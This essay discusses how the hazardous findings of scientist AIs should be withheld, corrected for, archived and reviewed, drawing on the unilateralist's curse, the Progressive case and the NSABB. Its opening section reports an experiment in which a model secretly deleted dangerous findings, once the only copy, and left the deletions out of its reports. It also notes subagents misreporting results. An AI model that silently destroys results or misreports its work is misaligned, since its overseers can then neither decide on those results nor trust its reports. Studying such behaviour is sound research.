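A laboratory can't account for a finding that its own model has hidden. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested whether language models would hide a finding. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could find in a lifetime. The model had to report its progress to an organisation, and the report was the only message it could send. They also told it that such reports often leaked to the military.

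Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional findings from mathematics, biology or physics. Each field had eight possible main findings, five of them dual-use. In one case, the model had supposedly proved that a computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption. The researchers never mentioned weapons or told the models that a finding was dangerous, so each model had to recognize any danger on its own.

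OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it deleted the result without reporting the deletion. In one episode, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. OpenAI's newer Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the finding, and they reported every deletion.

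A careful scientist might leave a dangerous result out of a report that could leak, especially with no safer way to tell anyone. Deleting the only copy is worse, because nobody else can then decide what to do with it. If a laboratory's model deleted 57% of its hazardous findings without reporting them, the laboratory would never learn that they existed, and any list it published of withheld results would omit them.

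However, the setting was artificial. The models had no colleague to consult and no secure channel, and the claim that no human could find the result made secrecy look more effective than it usually is. The post has not been peer reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models, and the figures may not hold for all of them. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in real work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which he already considered highly aware.

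Evidence from more realistic work is mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which an agent did all the engineering for a research project. Reviewers found no evidence that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. Its subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. The agent had no dangerous discovery to report in either project. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports of their work, so models may omit information for reasons unrelated to hazard.

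A scientist AI that worked as planned would have no motive to hide a result, and its developer could log every answer the guardrail withheld.

### Correcting for missing results

Pollsters know that some kinds of people rarely answer surveys, so they give more weight to those who do. Readers could correct a filtered literature in the same way if they knew each result's chance of publication. In the virus example, the laboratory published one in five of the +2 results, so each of the two published ones should count five times:

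Corrected average: (2 × 5 × 2 + 10 × −1) / (2 × 5 + 10) = +0.5

This correction is fragile. If readers thought the laboratory had published two in five, they would get an average of zero. If the laboratory had withheld all ten +2 results, readers would have none to count more heavily, so no factor could recover the true average. The most hazardous results are also the least likely to be published, so the few that are may not represent the rest.

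Readers can't calculate the factor without information from the laboratory, which could provide it in a public notice. The more precise the notice, the more it helps both honest readers and attackers.

| What the laboratory announces | What readers can infer about the true average | What an attacker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5, which is wrong | Little |
| Some results are missing | It may not be −0.5 | The subject may contain a hazard |
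| Eight results are missing, and all effects lie between −1 and +2 | Between −0.7 and +0.5 | How many results to look for |
| The same, and the missing effects are all positive | Between −0.3 and +0.5 | Eight more changes help the virus |
| The average of all twenty results | +0.5 | The missing effects average +2 |

The last row may look safe, because the laboratory releases only a single average. But anyone can subtract the published results from the total:

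Average of the missing results: (20 × 0.5 − 12 × −0.5) / 8 = +2

If the laboratory gave the average only as a range from 0 to 1, readers could still work out that the missing effects averaged between 0.75 and 3.25. An attacker who also knew which twenty changes the laboratory had tested could identify the eight missing ones by elimination.

### A notice about broken cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies issued a notice of this kind. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies had assessed the matter with the companies but did not name the affected systems.

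The notice gave cryptographers reason not to be reassured by the absence of a published attack, but they couldn't tell which ciphers to doubt. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still urged businesses to adopt newer algorithms quickly. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz put off writing about the discoveries in full until the situation was clearer.

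A vague notice was still useful here because organisations could act on it without knowing what the companies had found. The government already wanted them to move to algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. On that Monday, Anthropic had announced a method that quantum computers could use against post-quantum encryption, so even this advice was somewhat uncertain. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes such threats as largely hypothetical for now. A similar notice about an unnamed virus would give hospitals much less to act on, and attackers would still know that somebody had found something.

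A laboratory could draw less attention by publishing notices on a fixed schedule, such as a yearly count of the results it had withheld in each broad field, rounded to the nearest ten. An attacker could not link the number to a particular week or project. But a virologist could not tell from a count of 30 for all of biology whether the literature on one protein was complete.

### Sealed archives

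A laboratory could deposit each withheld finding in a sealed archive with a release date instead of revealing more now. Future scientists could then correct the record and check whether the reviewers' fears of harm had been realistic. The archive would also prevent the laboratory from secretly discarding a result that embarrassed it. Clark and colleagues similarly suggest that journals could let authors make the reviews of their rejected papers public after an embargo.

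A release date works best when the hazard will expire. A laboratory could release a toxin's sequence once an antitoxin existed, or an attack on a cipher once people had replaced the cipher. For a mechanism that makes a pathogen deadlier, nobody may be able to name a safe date. The laboratory could let reviewers extend the secrecy every few years, but they might extend it indefinitely, as American officials have done with some secrecy orders.

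An archive also puts many dangerous findings in one place. CBS News points out that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods that AI companies discover, and that people using AI tools have shown that these companies can be hacked. A laboratory could split each file among several custodians, so that a thief would have to rob more than one. That would not help if the thief broke into the laboratory before it sealed the file.

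While the archive is sealed, approved researchers could check their conclusions against it. A gene-therapy team about to abandon its virus could ask a custodian whether the hidden results would change its decision, and the custodian could answer yes or no. A yes would save the team from a serious mistake without identifying any of the eight changes. The custodian would have to limit the number of questions, because a team that asked about each change separately could reconstruct the whole list.

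## Who decides what is published?

In 2026, the company that owned a withheld model usually decided whether to publish the model's findings. It could ask outsiders for advice but rarely let them decide. The company knows the most about a finding and can act quickly. But if several companies discover the same hazardous theory, it becomes public as soon as the least cautious of them publishes it. American law gives the government little power to prevent this, except in a few subjects such as nuclear weapons.

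### Knowledge, power and bias

| Who might decide | What they know | What they can do | What could bias them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The finding, how the model reached it, and any tests | Publish or withhold | Publicity, rivalry, sales |
| Journal | What the authors submit | Reject a paper, but not keep it off the internet | Wanting to publish important papers |
| Funder | The research plan and progress reports | Attach conditions to its money | Wanting its projects to succeed |
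| National government | Intelligence about attackers, and whatever the developer shares | Pass laws, classify its own research, sometimes go to court | Military advantage, fear of blame |
| International body | What its members share | Whatever its members agree to | Rivalry between members |

A developer who fully understands a theory may still not know whether attackers already have it, which is one of the main questions in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. An intelligence agency might know, but one that breaks foreign codes could also want to keep an attack on a cipher for its own use, even if publishing the attack would make everyone else safer.

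Funders have more influence over a scientist AI than over most commercial models. LawZero depends on outside money, so Canada and Germany could make their support conditional on an agreed publication policy. They have no such influence over a company that pays for research from its own revenue.

### The developer's choice in 2026

Anthropic consulted outsiders before releasing its attacks on HAWK and AES, but in its account it mentions nobody who could have stopped publication. The company planned a workshop with academics on what language models mean for cryptography. It also wanted outside help deciding how to handle attacks on systems in use, but did not say who should decide if the outsiders disagreed.

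OpenAI went further with its Yang–Mills proof by letting five physicists choose the release date, but it still chose which result to give them.

Large developers' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, mainly set conditions for developing and releasing models, so developers need a separate rule for publishing findings. Anthropic's request for outside help suggests that in July it had no settled rule for publishing attacks on systems in use.

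### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five developers hold the same hazardous result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

With ten developers it would be 89%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can arise even when everyone is careful and wants only the common good, because the person with the most optimistic estimate acts and the others can't undo it. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

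One example is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. He reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

In their mathematical model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N people wrongly goes ahead is:

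P = 1 − F(−true value)^N

Suppose people's errors in judging a finding's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and a group of five has a 58% chance that somebody will. If the true value is −3, the group's chance is under 1%. The curse is therefore worst for findings that are only moderately harmful compared with the size of these errors. A theory that would obviously help start a pandemic is fairly safe with five well-meaning developers. A general theory whose uses are hard to foresee is much less safe, because people make larger errors in judging it.

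The 67% figure also assumes that the developers make mistakes independently. Companies that use similar models and consult the same experts will often be wrong together. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be only 20%, but a second company's opinion would then add no information.

### Talking, raising the bar and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

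Developers could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone publishes. This might resolve disagreements about whether to publish, but a developer may not know who else has the result, and asking around would spread the hazard. Well-informed people can also still disagree.

A developer that can't talk to the others can set a higher standard for publishing. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else would have published, so it should judge the value of publishing as if everyone else with the result had found it harmful. In an example where true values and the errors in people's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that someone acting alone should go ahead whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Real developers could not score a theory this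 precisely and often would not know how many others had it, but they could still require a larger expected benefit when they suspect that rivals are holding back the same result.

The third approach is to defer to a group or an institution, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer could still believe that publication was right but accept the group's decision. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though few people would accept it. Biologists took a more practical course in 1974, when a large group of them paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

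Developers could also vote on what to publish. Suppose five developers share 1,000 findings, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are beneficial, and each developer independently misjudges 20% of each kind.

| Rule | Harmful findings published (of 10) | Beneficial findings withheld (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer may publish | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| One chosen developer decides | 2 | 198 |
| Majority vote | 0.6 | 57 |
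| All five must agree | 0.003 | 666 |

Compared with letting anyone publish, a majority vote stops about six harmful publications but also suppresses 57 beneficial ones. On these figures, the vote is worthwhile only if the average harmful publication does more than about nine times as much damage as the average beneficial one does good. A publication that led to a pandemic would easily meet that condition, but one that revealed a minor software flaw might not.

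Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Voting would block fewer harmless findings if it applied only to those that reviewers had already flagged. In the earlier review example, reviewers flagged about 500 of the 9,990 harmless findings. A majority vote on only the flagged findings would block about 29 harmless ones, compared with about 580 if every finding went to a vote.

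Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. Limiting the vote to those able to publish, the obvious choice, would exclude the people a pandemic would kill. It would also exclude any company that thought the research too dangerous to begin, which would bias the vote towards publication. But it may be unfair to give a vote to a company that plans to publish regardless of the vote.

### Does conformity suppress good ideas?

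Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues' paper concedes that history does not clearly support conformity.

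Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that unilateral action may have done good in the past because it offset excessive deference to authority. Scientists now win prizes for being first, as in the race to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, so little of that deference may remain.

Another reply, specific to hazardous theories, is that a group can correct a mistaken decision to withhold a theory by publishing it later, but it can't undo publication. This favours conformity as long as the group reconsiders its decisions. The argument is weaker for a theory that could lead to a treatment, because some patients will die during the delay.

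### The hydrogen bomb article

The Progressive case shows how far an American court has gone to stop publication. In February 1979, The Progressive, a magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

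The Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons regardless of who produces it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act could therefore apply to Morland, who had worked from public sources, and as written it would also apply to a scientist AI that derived a weapon design from published physics.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the restricted parts of its article. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to the irreversible harm of a nuclear war.

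Warren didn't think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, because building one takes advanced industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. In the 1930s, French physicists working on chain reactions had overlooked a simple point about how neutrons multiply, and nobody noticed for about a year. Warren concluded that "once basic concepts are learned, the remainder of the process may easily follow". MacKenzie and Spinardi's history of weapons programmes suggests the remainder is harder than he thought, since it took thousands of people at Los Alamos.

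Warren also doubted that a court was the best place to settle the matter. He offered both sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The panel would have had ten days to report on which passages to delete. The sides did not settle, and he issued the order.

The order lasted six months. It applied to the magazine, but not to Chuck Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. He described his own weapon design in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter in September. The government then abandoned its case, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, dismissed it on 1 October. The magazine printed the article in November. An encyclopedia entry, MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, calls the case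 one of the few in which an American court has stopped a publication in advance.

The case only weakly supports controlling other kinds of theory. No higher court approved Warren's reasoning. He said the most important difference from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing, was that a specific law applied. He added that the danger would have justified his order even without the law, but another judge might disagree. No equivalent law makes a theory about viruses secret as soon as it is conceived. The government would have to show something close to direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which would be difficult if the theory might help an attacker only ten years from now.

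### Research policy and export controls

American policy on research also favours openness. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies are supposed to classify it. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work, so it does not protect a company's secret theories, but it also gives the government no power over them.

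Export controls can apply to private companies. Under American rules, giving certain technical information to a foreigner can count as an export and require a licence. With some exceptions, the rules for civilian and dual-use technology do not cover information that its owner makes freely available to the public. A company might therefore need a licence to share the hazardous part of a theory with ten vetted foreign scientists, but not to put the whole theory on its website. The rules could discourage tiered access, which is usually the safer choice.

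The Netherlands has treated publication as an export. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his H5N1 paper to *Science*, under European rules on dual-use goods and technology. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover his paper. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

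A government that used export rules this way could stop a hazardous paper without first proving immediate harm to a judge. But the rules are based on lists of controlled items, such as particular pathogens, so a general theory might not be covered. The case also shows how one country can affect another's decision. The American advisers had already recommended full publication when the Dutch government granted the licence.

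### Four models for a deciding body

After disputes in 1978 over secrecy orders on cipher devices, American academics and the NSA looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group proposed that researchers voluntarily send the agency their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse, and a five-member advisory committee would consider disagreements. George Davida, a member of the group whose device had been under a secrecy order, dissented from the proposal.

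Such a review lets authors benefit from secret knowledge without revealing much of it, since the agency can object to a passage without fully explaining why. It would be easy to arrange today because only a few companies have the most capable models, and Anthropic's practice of sharing advance copies already resembles it. But it depends on authors volunteering and on trust in a reviewer that benefits when foreign ciphers are weak.

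The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had outside experts and no stake in code-breaking. But its advice on the H5N1 papers took effect only because the funder and the journals followed it, and a private company can publish its findings without a government funder or a journal.

The British AI Biosecurity Lab has more money but a different job. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to reproduce the government's announcement, gives the lab two initial tasks: detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Hindustan Times lists keeping AI from helping weapon-builders as a separate objective, but the announcement does not. The announcement also gives the lab no say over publications. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports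 that further details of the remit had yet to emerge.

If the government asked the lab to review theories, the lab's independence would be in doubt. It will be a non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised it up to £200 million, twice the government's contribution, mostly as computing and access to their models. The lab might hesitate to block a paper by a company whose models it needed every day. Its work on vaccines and early detection could still make some theories safer to publish.

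Britain's AI Security Institute has more relevant experience. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Government experts can evidently work fast enough to be useful. But the institute was testing a model rather than reviewing a theory, and it relied on Anthropic for access. The government is giving the institute another £120 million. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees both bodies as part of a British strategy to build AI institutions outside existing departments.

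Bengio's proposal is the most ambitious. He told Wiblin that a coalition of countries, democratic ones at first, should commit to developing advanced AI safely, sharing its benefits and never using it to dominate others. He thinks any single company or government is too likely to abuse the power advanced AI would give it, and that a diverse group could better withstand one bad member. Canada, the UK, the EU and Australia might start the coalition. Treaties with distrustful rivals would also need ways to verify compliance, and he wants governments to fund research on verification.

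The proposal concerns control of AI, not publication, but a coalition that ran a scientist AI would have to decide what to publish. The coalition could share a withheld treatment among its members, and it would be harder for one country to keep a theory as a weapon. But more people would read the theories, which would make a leak more likely. If each reader had a 1% chance of leaking per year, the invented rate used earlier, ten countries with 20 readers each would have an 87% chance of a leak within a year. The members could reduce this risk by agreeing on the rules and letting only a small panel read the theories.

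| Model | Power over publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cryptography review | Could ask for changes | Relied on volunteers, and the reviewer had its own interests |
| NSABB | Could advise the government | Little influence over private companies |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | None announced | Depends partly on AI companies |
| Bengio's coalition | Whatever its members agreed | Does not exist, and outsiders could still publish |

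### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for letting the developer decide what to publish is that every alternative requires telling more people about the hazard, and their judgment may be worse than the developer's. The developer already has the theory, the evidence and a model that can look for countermeasures. Officials have erred toward both too little secrecy and too much. The British War Office turned down Szilard's secret patent, and the NSA tried to suppress a speech scrambler over its own experts' objections. A government with a veto could also use it to hide an embarrassing result or to keep a weapon for itself. A committee could be too slow when a cipher's users need a warning within days.

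The argument against letting the developer decide is that it gains from its decision while other people bear most of the risk. A spectacular discovery attracts customers and investors, and a rival may be about to announce the same one. The company can also withhold a theory to protect its products while claiming that the theory is hazardous. Rishi Sunak, who founded the AI Security Institute as prime minister, told The Star that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". Even a company with perfect motives can't solve the unilateralist's curse alone, because other companies can still publish what it withholds.

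Publishing would keep much of its speed if developers could publish ordinary findings freely but needed an outside body's approval for flagged ones. Suppose each outside body wrongly approves 20% of hazardous findings, again independently.

| Arrangement for five developers with the same hazardous finding | Chance that it becomes public |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | 67% |
| Each also needs approval from a separate national body | 18% |
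| Four need approval, and the fifth is in a country with no such body | 32% |
| All need approval from one shared body | 13% |

National bodies would achieve most of the reduction, so countries need not wait for a treaty to set them up. One country without a body would undo a good part of that reduction and give developers who wanted to publish a reason to move there. The outside bodies would also block some harmless findings, so each would need a deadline for its decisions and a way for developers to appeal.
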